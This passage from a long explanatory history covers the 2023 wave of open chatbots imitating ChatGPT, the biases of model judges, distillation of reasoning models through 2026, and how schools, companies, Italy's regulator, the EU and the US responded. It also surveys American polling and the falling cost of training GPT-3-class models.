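So an untuned base model, which often did not follow instructions, was rated at 68% of ChatGPT's quality. On a scale this compressed, 92% does not mean that a chatbot can do 92% of what ChatGPT can. The result is less favorable to Vicuna when counted by question. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better on 45% of the questions and ChatGPT's as better on the other 55%.

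LMSYS had marked its figure with an asterisk and a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", but the note attracted much less attention than the figure. LMSYS also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging programming and mathematics, and Sernau too called the method suspect.

### How model judges go wrong

A judge should give the same verdict whichever answer it reads first. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, ran the Vicuna comparison in both orders. LMSYS's prompt told the judge not to let the order affect its decision, but it did:

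| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's wins when shown first | Vicuna's wins when shown second | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 37.5% | 90% | 42 of 80 |

GPT-4 reliably rated Vicuna above Alpaca. But its scores for Vicuna and ChatGPT were close, and Vicuna could win half of the questions or a quarter depending on the order of the answers. The method was therefore least reliable for the comparison in dispute.

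Three of the researchers then judged each of the 80 pairs themselves as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4's verdict matched their majority in 52.7% of cases. The individual researchers matched it in 71.7% on average, though each of them had a vote in that majority. Two changes improved GPT-4's agreement. The researchers had it write its explanation before the scores, because a model produces text in sequence and a later explanation cannot influence the score. They also averaged the scores over both orders of the answers. Together, with several samples for each order, these changes raised agreement to 62.5%, at a cost of about $6 for the whole set, compared with $30 for one human judge.

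The Vicuna team examined the problem in a longer paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). It found the same dependence on order in every judge it tested, and most judges favoured the first answer. It also tested whether judges preferred longer answers, by adding repetition to answers that contained a numbered list. It could not determine whether models favour their own answers, because the differences were too small and the data too limited. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which describes a tool for analysing such evaluations, re-examined the published judgments and found that GPT-4 did seem to prefer its own answers slightly. Longer answers won more often with both GPT-4 and the human experts.

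In that paper GPT-4 agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, which is probably compatible with the 52.7%. When one answer is clearly better, agreement is easy and the order of the answers matters much less. A judge can rank a mixed group of strong and weak chatbots well and still be unable to tell whether two similar ones are equally good.

Newer judges still have the problem. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance, but both models were significantly affected by order on 24 of the individual questions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the preference for length differs between model families, so a correction developed for one company's judge may not work for another's.

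### What human raters found

Human ratings avoid some of these faults, and two of the open projects had collected them. For *Koala*, a Berkeley team asked about 100 crowd workers to compare answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. On 180 real requests that users had posted online, Koala tied with or beat ChatGPT in more than half of the cases. In his timeline, Sernau listed this result under a heading that real people could not tell the two apart, but his summary below it more accurately noted that ChatGPT still had a slight edge. Counting ties in Koala's favour also makes the result look closer than counting only wins would.

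The results also depended on which requests the chatbots were given. On Alpaca's test set, Koala did about as well as Alpaca. On the Koala team's own set, it equalled or beat Alpaca in 70% of comparisons, and the team acknowledged that those requests resembled Koala's training data.

The memo reports a preference of 48.3% for OpenAssistant against 51.7% for ChatGPT. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers contributed 152,867 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Sernau wrote that the dataset made reinforcement learning from human feedback cheap for small experimenters. It was cheap because the volunteers had worked for free. They completed over 625,000 tasks, and at an assumed two minutes per task and $15 an hour, their labour would have cost more than $300,000.

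The Koala team had noticed that its chatbot made false statements in a highly confident tone, a problem that the ratings did not show. The team suspected that small models pick up the confident style of large ones before they become as accurate. In late May the same five researchers and three colleagues published a test of that suspicion.

### *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied imitation models, which are weaker models fine-tuned on the outputs of a stronger one. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on amounts of imitation data ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Even the largest amount was only 0.015% of the trillion tokens on which Meta had trained each LLaMA model.

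The team built two datasets. The first, for imitating ChatGPT in general, combined about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from an existing research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public chat servers. The second targeted one skill, answering short factual questions like those in Natural Questions, a test based on Wikipedia. A typical question asks for the name of the bird in *The Lion King* (Zazu). The team started with ten such questions and their answers, and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more.

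At first, the general imitation models impressed the researchers themselves. Then 71 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests. Three workers judged each pair, blind and in random order. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

The researchers next used tests with fixed answers: MMLU for knowledge, HumanEval for programming and Natural Questions for facts. On every one of them, general imitation left the base model's score unchanged or lowered it, and adding more imitation data did not help. Moving to a larger base model did. The scores on Natural Questions, in percent, show the contrast between the two datasets:

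| Model | No imitation data | General ChatGPT conversations | 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

General imitation lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 15, further from ChatGPT's, while 6,000 targeted examples raised it to 27, closing 7 of the 11 points between them. The drop may reflect longer answers rather than lost facts, because the test counts only exact matches and a model trained on chat tends to answer at length. The researchers also attribute such losses to a conflict between conversational training and the format of the tests. The gain probably has a similar cause, since 6,000 short answers can hold few of the facts tested but can train a model to state briefly what it has already learned.

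Gudibande and colleagues described fine-tuning as a lightweight way to get a model to use knowledge from its original training. Imitating a better model can therefore do harm, because an answer containing a fact that the weaker model never learned trains the weaker model to guess. OpenAI had given a similar explanation for some of ChatGPT's false answers.

### Why the raters missed it

Style did transfer, almost completely. The team compared the imitation model's answers with ChatGPT's, and as an upper limit compared ChatGPT with a second answer of its own to the same request:

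| Feature of the answers | LLaMA, untuned | After 150 million tokens of imitation | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained how one machine-learning method improves on another, giving an overview followed by a list of differences and then a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was completely wrong. A crowd worker without training in the subject would have had to look up each statement to notice the errors, and paid raters had little time for that.

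The human comparison also understated the gap. The team had removed programming tasks and requests in other languages because the crowd workers could not assess them reliably. The team's targeted tests later found no improvement in programming, one of the areas where ChatGPT's lead was easiest to demonstrate.

The ratings still had some value. In a sample of 50 requests from ShareGPT, 31% asked the model to write something and 8% asked for ideas, and for many of these the user wants a fluent, well-organised answer. The imitation models also copied ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text. A cheap chatbot may have been nearly as good as ChatGPT for someone who wanted help with a birthday speech, but it was a mistake to infer from such requests that it was as good at everything.

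The researchers listed limits to their study. Some of the test questions might have been in ChatGPT's training data, which would exaggerate its lead. They tried only plain fine-tuning on collected answers, not reinforcement learning or more selective ways of gathering data. They also said that matching ChatGPT broadly might be possible with an enormous and much more varied dataset. They advised the open community to build better base models. They concluded that companies could defend an advantage in base models, but that rivals could easily copy one that consisted of private fine-tuning data on top of a widely available model.

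### LIMA and Orca

A week earlier, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar view of fine-tuning in *LIMA*. They tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples, most chosen from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and the rest largely written by the team. On 300 requests, people rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Bard's in 58%. A LLaMA of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples did worse.

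The team inferred that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. This supports Sernau on the quality of data but contradicts him on the importance of size. If tuning adds so little, tuning a small model repeatedly will not make up for its weaker base. The 43% figure is a preference rating and has the same weaknesses as Koala's.

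*Orca* was a more direct challenge to the study. Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft suspected that earlier imitation models had failed because they were trained only on short answers. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their reasoning step by step. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 5 million of ChatGPT's responses, followed by 1 million of GPT-4's. In total, that was more than 100 times as many examples as Alpaca had.

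Orca scored 49.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Vicuna, built on the same base model, scored 23.3%, ChatGPT 48.9% and GPT-4 67.4%. These tasks have correct answers, so a confident tone could not have produced the result. But Orca scored lower than ChatGPT on admission tests such as the LSAT. Its training requests came from a collection of standard language tasks, which resemble BIG-Bench Hard more than ordinary conversations do, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. Imitation had transferred some reasoning skill to Orca, but it needed the kind of large dataset that Gudibande's team had thought necessary.

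### Copying reasoning in 2025 and 2026

The evidence for Orca's approach became much stronger in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) also used R1 to generate about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned smaller models from Meta and Alibaba on them, a method researchers call distillation.

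The smaller models became far better at mathematics. On AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, the distilled model with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5% of the problems and the one with 32 billion solved 72.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no such training in reasoning, solved 9.3%. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's examples. That model solved 47.0%, so training on R1's examples worked better.

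A few weeks later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* how little data this could take. They chose 1,000 difficult questions, collected reasoning from a Google model and tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on it. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, about 7 GPU-hours. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the model solved 8 (27%) before tuning, 15 (50%) after it, and 17 (57%) when the software made it continue when it would have stopped early.

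These results contradict the broad version of the 2023 finding, that a modest amount of fine-tuning gives little or no improvement in problem solving. They don't clearly refute the claim that imitation transfers only style, because the base models were far stronger than the LLaMA of 2023 and already contained most of the mathematics that the problems require. A written chain of reasoning shows a model how to use that knowledge by trying an approach, checking the result and starting again. The examples also concentrated on problems with checkable answers, much as the 6,000 factual questions had concentrated on one skill. The advice to start from a better base model has held up well.

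By 2026 the leading companies treated copying as a serious commercial threat. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its chatbot Claude. It said they had targeted Claude's strengths, including programming and the use of software tools. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US Congress the same month. The accusations come from competitors with an interest in stricter rules. If Anthropic's figure is right, the three companies together gathered about 300 times as many examples as the Alpaca team, which suggests that they found copying worthwhile but harder than the 2023 projects had implied.

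### How far behind open-weight models are, and what became of the memo's predictions

Open-weight models caught up with the closed models of 2023, mainly because companies trained better base models. *The Open-Source Advantage in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Manchanda, Boettcher and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mistral 7B, a small French model, outperformed GPT-3.5 on several language tests, and that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 88.5% on MMLU. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% in March 2023. The paper argues in favour of open models, and its comparison, dated October 2025, shows all the models close together on MMLU. This is weak evidence that open and closed models were equally good, because by then all strong models scored near the top of that test, and the closed models the paper discusses, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were no longer the best available.

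Measuring how many months open models lag behind closed ones is more informative, since it shows how long an advantage lasts. Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. The two methods differ, so it is uncertain whether the lag shrank. At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind, and such comparisons leave out the stronger models that companies have not released.

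Sernau was right that fine-tuning would stay cheap and that small, carefully chosen datasets could do a great deal, as *LIMA* and *s1* confirmed. He was also largely right that no company could keep its methods to itself for long. After DeepSeek's success, the economics blog Noahpinion drew much the same lesson, that language models have little moat and many organisations will be able to build good ones. DeepSeek showed that a well-equipped company could catch up with OpenAI, but it did so by training a base model with 671 billion parameters, which one person could not do in an evening on a laptop.

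He was wrong that stacks of cheap updates to small models would overtake large ones. Each new generation of open models came from another expensive training run. Open alternatives have not surpassed OpenAI either, although he expected they eventually would unless it changed its stance on openness. Meta did not keep the position he thought it had won, since the leading open-weight models are now Chinese.

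The claim that people would not pay for a restricted model depended on free ones being comparable in quality. ChatGPT had over 100 million paid subscriptions by December 2026, so for many customers the free models evidently were not comparable, or convenience mattered more. Google did lose ground, but to other companies that keep their best models closed. When Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become its chairman, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic.

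## How schools, companies and governments reacted in 2023

In November 2022 hardly any institution had rules for a chatbot that anyone could open in a browser, so the first responses relied on existing tools and laws. Schools used their lists of blocked websites, and Italy's regulator used a general privacy law. EU lawmakers had been writing an AI law since 2021 but had designed it for products with one known use.

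### Schools

New York City, the largest school district in the United States, had no policy on chatbots. According to Government Technology, its education department added ChatGPT to a list of restricted websites in December 2022, after schools asked it to. The list also included YouTube, Netflix and Roblox. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* made the block public in early January 2023. The department said it was worried about harm to learning and about the safety and accuracy of the chatbot's answers. Los Angeles had also blocked ChatGPT in December, and Baltimore, Seattle and Oakland soon did the same.

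The block covered only the department's own devices and networks, and schools could ask for an exception. Students could still use ChatGPT at home, where they write most of their essays, so the block did little to stop the cheating that worried teachers. Adam Stevens, a history teacher in Brooklyn, told Chalkbeat that blocking the program was counterproductive and compared the alarm to earlier fears about Google. He thought ChatGPT threatened schools mainly because they had trained students to collect points under a fixed marking scheme. Some experts cited in Klein (2023), *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools. Should Other Districts Follow?*, thought other districts would make a huge mistake by copying the city.

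On 18 May David Banks, the head of the school system, reversed course. He wrote in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that the city would now encourage teachers and students to explore the technology, though he still considered the initial caution justified. He promised teaching materials and a shared collection of examples. It was unclear whether any restriction would remain, and the department had not replied to Education Week's inquiry when *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* (Klein, 2023) was published. *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) reports that the city announced an AI Policy Lab in October to guide its approach.

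Detailed rules came more than three years after the block, when the New York City Department of Education (2026) released its AI guidance for educators in March 2026. Six months later, the city announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI tools for students up to eighth grade, which affects nearly 600,000 children, two thirds of the total (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Los Angeles announced a moratorium in the same week (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026). New York's new restriction is more deliberate than the old one because it depends on students' age and has an end date.

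### Companies

Employers had rules on confidential data, but many employees did not think of typing something into a chatbot as sharing it with an outsider. Anything they typed into ChatGPT went to OpenAI's servers, and by default OpenAI could use it to train later models.

Samsung's semiconductor division had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT from 11 March 2023, according to the business magazine Economist Korea. Within weeks it found three cases in which engineers had uploaded sensitive company information, according to *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023). On 1 May Samsung told staff at one of its biggest divisions that they could no longer use such tools on company computers, tablets and phones or on internal networks. It explained in a memo that data on external servers is hard to retrieve and delete and might reach other users, according to The Japan Times (2023), which drew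 on a Bloomberg report. Employees who broke the rule risked dismissal, according to Fortune (2023). In an internal survey in April, 65% of respondents had called the tools a security risk.

Samsung meant the ban to last only until it had created a secure environment for AI tools, according to IBTimes UK's *Samsung bans use of AI tools like ChatGPT over security concerns*. It was already building its own software for translation, summaries and programming, and in November 2023 it presented Gauss, a family of in-house models. The bank JPMorgan Chase also restricted ChatGPT, in February 2023, and in 2024 it gave tens of thousands of employees an assistant that ran on OpenAI's models under the bank's own controls.

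OpenAI solved part of the problem in August 2023 by releasing ChatGPT Enterprise, a paid version whose terms rule out training on customers' data. ChatGPT had by then spread through offices for nine months without a version designed for them, and companies imposed many of the bans during that period.

### Italy's block

European regulators could act against ChatGPT under existing privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and companies train language models on web pages that contain a lot of it. On 20 March 2023 a fault at OpenAI exposed some users' data to others. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial Intelligence, Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ChatGPT* (2023) gives the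 grounds as unlawful collection of personal data and the lack of any age check.

OpenAI closed the service to Italian users and began to negotiate. In Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*, a statement of 12 April, the authority listed what the company had to do by the end of the month. It had to:

- explain to users and non-users how it processed their data;
- base training on either consent or "legitimate interest", instead of claiming that its contract with users required it;
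- let people have false statements about themselves corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible;
- let people object to the use of their data for training;
- ask users' ages, and later introduce a system to keep out children under 13.

ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the authority lifted the block on 28 April, after OpenAI had sent it a description of the changes. The block had lasted 29 days.

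The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and announced the fine in December. It found that OpenAI had not reported the data breach to it, had trained its models without establishing a legal basis, had informed people poorly and had no way of verifying ages. It also faulted the company for not running a public information campaign that the authority had ordered in April 2023. In March 2025 a court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision.

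The Tribunale di Roma (2026) considered only whether the Italian authority, the Garante, had been entitled to decide the case. Under the GDPR, a company active in several EU countries answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its European base. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT. It founded an Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian block, and the Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary in February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then. The court disagreed and held that any case without a final decision should have moved to Ireland.

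It is unclear what will happen to the allegations. In *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take them up. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis by legal scholars, disputes this because Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. In that case, no regulator could punish what the company did at launch. In November 2026, the annulment was still the last event in the chronology in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*.

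The brief emergency order achieved more than the long investigation. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that within weeks OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training, while no other European authority has published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period.

### The call for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write common safety rules that independent auditors could check. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Early signatories included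 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed.

Critics objected to the letter for conflicting reasons. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, said the letter focused on hypothetical future minds. They wanted regulators to address harm that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, and called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, opposed any pause in research, saying it would delay useful applications.

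No major laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. Google told developers in May that it was training Gemini, which it presented in December as its rival to GPT-4. Musk had registered an AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared, and announced it in July.

The letter's effect on public debate is harder to measure. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a summit in Britain in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety. Neither the letter nor these steps slowed training. The letter probably contributed to the attention to AI's risks, but GPT-4 would have drawn much of it anyway.

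### The EU AI Act, rewritten along the way

The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, earlier than almost any other government. The proposal sorted systems by their intended purpose. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed strict duties on high-risk ones, such as selecting job applicants or marking exams. Chatbot providers would have had to make sure users knew they were talking to a machine. This approach suits a product with one use, but the same language model can draft a poem or rank job applicants. The proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, so most duties would have fallen on whoever used one for a high-risk purpose.

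EU lawmakers were working on rules for general-purpose AI systems before ChatGPT appeared, but they did not foresee how soon they would need them. France, which chaired the negotiations among member states in the first half of 2022, proposed duties for these systems that May. The member states agreed on their joint position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch and too soon for it to have had much influence. They extended the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems but left the details to the Commission, which would have had up to 18 months after the law took effect to work them out.

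The European Parliament went further in June 2023 with a version of the AI Act that required developers of large general models to assess and reduce risks, and developers of text and image generators to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. In November France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for the models themselves and suggested codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European start-ups. Negotiators settled the dispute in December by requiring all developers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright law and summarise their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times the compute used to train PaLM.

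The act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began three years and eight months after ChatGPT's launch. Most rules for high-risk uses were also originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until 2028.

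### The American executive order

The United States had even less regulation in place. In October 2022 the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a list of principles without legal force. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised President Biden that they would have outsiders test their models before release.

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that imposed a few binding duties. Congress had passed no AI law he could use, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company that was training or planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to inform the government, say who held the weights and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was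 10²³ FLOP.

The general threshold was about 40 times PaLM's compute, so it was aimed at the next generation of models. A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as better methods produce more capable models with the same compute. But the order did not last long enough for this to matter much. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after the order was issued. The Commerce Department had also set up an institute for testing AI models soon after the order, and this survived under a new name and with less emphasis on safety.

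### What Americans thought

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, had asked Americans how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life before most of them had heard of ChatGPT, and it has kept asking. Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) compares the first three surveys, and Pew Research Center gives the figures for June 2026:

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
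|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern barely moved in the first year and then rose by 14 points in eight months. The 2023 survey included 11,201 people, so the change is too large to be due to chance. The December 2022 survey took place just after ChatGPT's launch, but few people had used the chatbot by then.

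The poll question covers AI in general, so the polls do not show that ChatGPT itself caused the rise. In those months Americans also read about the pause letter, hostile messages from Bing's chatbot and students' cheating. People could also be concerned about AI without expecting it to harm them personally. According to TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It*, few thought the technology would have a significant effect on their own jobs. The figure for June 2026 is the same as in 2023, although the models had become far more capable and many more people used them. People seem to have reacted more to the technology's arrival than to its later progress.

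### Did institutions overreact?

Some evidence suggests that the alarm of 2023 was out of proportion to the effects, which came slowly. Pew found that 13% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork by autumn 2023, and 26% a year later. Victor Lee and Denise Pope of Stanford University, who had surveyed high-school students about cheating for years, found that 60 to 70% admitted to some recent cheating both before and after ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to change, and found no measurable effect on earnings or working hours two years after ChatGPT's launch.

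This evidence most weakens the case for the school bans. They were meant to stop a wave of cheating that had not shown up in the surveys, and they could not have stopped cheating at home. But the evidence is limited. Students may underreport cheating, and the total could stay stable even if some switched from copying classmates to copying a chatbot. The Danish results also cover only the first two years.

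Samsung's case is different, because its engineers had leaked data within weeks of being allowed to use ChatGPT. Waiting for more evidence would have risked more leaks. In Italy, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, estimated that programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the block. Output then recovered, and more people used tools that hide their location, which suggests that many got around the block. The block lasted four weeks and led OpenAI to give people in Italy and elsewhere more control over their data, which seems worth the inconvenience.

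A lack of preparation can lead an institution to overreact. Banks wrote in the same essay that ChatGPT had disrupted the city's plans for the year and that the city's first response had shown "knee-jerk fear".

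## The cost of training: lower for a fixed quality, higher at the frontier

The European and American rules of 2023 both used a training-compute threshold to decide which models deserved the closest attention. The price of that compute and the quality of the model it can produce keep changing. Between 2020 and 2023, training a model as good as GPT-3 became roughly ten times cheaper. Over the same years, the cost of training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, more than doubled each year.

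### The price of matching GPT-3

OpenAI has never published GPT-3's training cost. In 2022 a researcher studying how quickly other organisations could copy the model estimated that its final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million. The estimate for Meta's OPT-175B, released in 2022, was only $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million). The researcher also estimated that a hypothetical model trained with Chinchilla's recipe of fewer parameters and more text would reach GPT-3's predicted loss for $0.29 million ($0.12 million to $0.78 million) on the developer's own chips, or $0.96 million ($0.38 million to $2.6 million) on chips rented at full price.

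Most of the first drop came from better hardware. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips, while Meta trained its model on the next generation, the A100, which rented for about the same price and could be up to six times as efficient. The method had hardly changed, since both models have 175 billion parameters.

The further saving came mainly from the method. The researcher calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, would match GPT-3 with a third of its compute. That alone would lower the cost from $1.7 million to about $0.57 million. The remaining drop to $0.29 million presumably reflects different assumptions about chip prices and how fully the run uses the chips.

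With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the least compute needed to match GPT-3's loss is 1.91 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 1.05 × 10²³. The two prices then rise to about $0.53 million and $1.7 million, so hardware contributed much more to the fall in cost than the method did.

The absolute figures are very uncertain. The 2022 estimate for GPT-3 was $49 million, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the hardware cost of GPT-3's whole development at $4 million, using a different method that counts only the value chips lose while a project uses them. The ratio between two models' costs is more reliable than either figure, provided both were estimated with the same method.

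Copying GPT-3 also took fewer people than building it. OpenAI's core team had about 25 members and Meta's about 11. Meta's engineers could use Megatron-LM, free software from Nvidia for spreading a large model over many chips. Megatron-LM still lacked some necessary features when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

### MosaicML's projection and its models

In September 2022 the San Francisco start-up MosaicML advertised a similar price. Venigalla and Li projected in *Mosaic LLMs* that training a model of GPT-3's quality would cost about $450,000. They measured how fast their software ran on 256 A100 chips and used the Chinchilla formula to choose the model's size and the amount of training text. In a poll of Twitter and LinkedIn users that month, about 60% had guessed more than $1 million and 80% more than $500,000.

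MosaicML had a commercial reason to publish a low figure, because it sold the platform on which customers would train such models. Its $450,000 figure was also a projection, because the company had not finished training the model. But in 2023 MosaicML completed two models that allow a partial check of the figure.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
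| Projection, September 2022 | 30 billion | 610 billion | 1.10 × 10²³ | $450,000 |
| MPT-7B, May 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 4.0 × 10²² | $200,000 |
| MPT-30B, June 2023 | 30 billion | 1.05 trillion | 1.89 × 10²³ | $700,000 |

According to Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B*, training the model took 9.5 days on 440 A100 chips at $2 per chip per hour, which comes to $200,640. MPT-7B was about as good as Meta's smallest LLaMA, the base model for the $600 chatbot Alpaca, and each had the highest score on six of twelve tests. MPT-7B's cost supports the figure of at least $165,000 for training that LLaMA model. Neither 7B model was as good as GPT-3.

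Databricks' *MPT-30B* reports that the model beat GPT-3 on six of nine tests with 60% of GPT-3's training compute. Naveen Rao, MosaicML's chief executive, told VentureBeat that it had cost $700,000 to train. If the whole run had used A100 chips at 46% of their peak speed, it would have taken about 366,000 GPU-hours and cost about $730,000 at $2 an hour. At the $2.50 an hour that MosaicML was charging customers by then, it would have cost about $915,000.

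The company had therefore been about right on the price of computation, but MPT-30B used 1.05 trillion training tokens, far more than the 610 billion in the projection and close to the 1.1 trillion that the corrected Chinchilla formula requires for a model of this size. So MPT-30B shows that $700,000, excluding salaries and preliminary experiments, was enough to match GPT-3, but it does not show that the $450,000 recipe would have done so.

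### A forecast of how many would follow

The researcher behind the 2022 estimates also forecast how many organisations would take advantage of the lower cost. By September 2022, about ten organisations or partnerships had built 13 models like GPT-3. These were models for general text with similar or better performance and at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute. The researcher was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had built one alone.

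The forecast started from the threefold saving that the Chinchilla recipe seemed to offer. Because a few organisations have very large budgets and many have smaller ones, about ten times as many should be able to afford training at a third of the cost. That gave an initial estimate of 100 newcomers by August 2024. The researcher then lowered the forecast to 20, judging that most of them would lack the expertise.

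No published count matches this forecast exactly. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed 81 models above 10²³ FLOP in April 2024, from 18 countries, and 86 more that may have passed that threshold. Another list by Epoch AI has over 180 models. These lists count models, not developers, and include systems that don't write text, such as the Go program AlphaGo.

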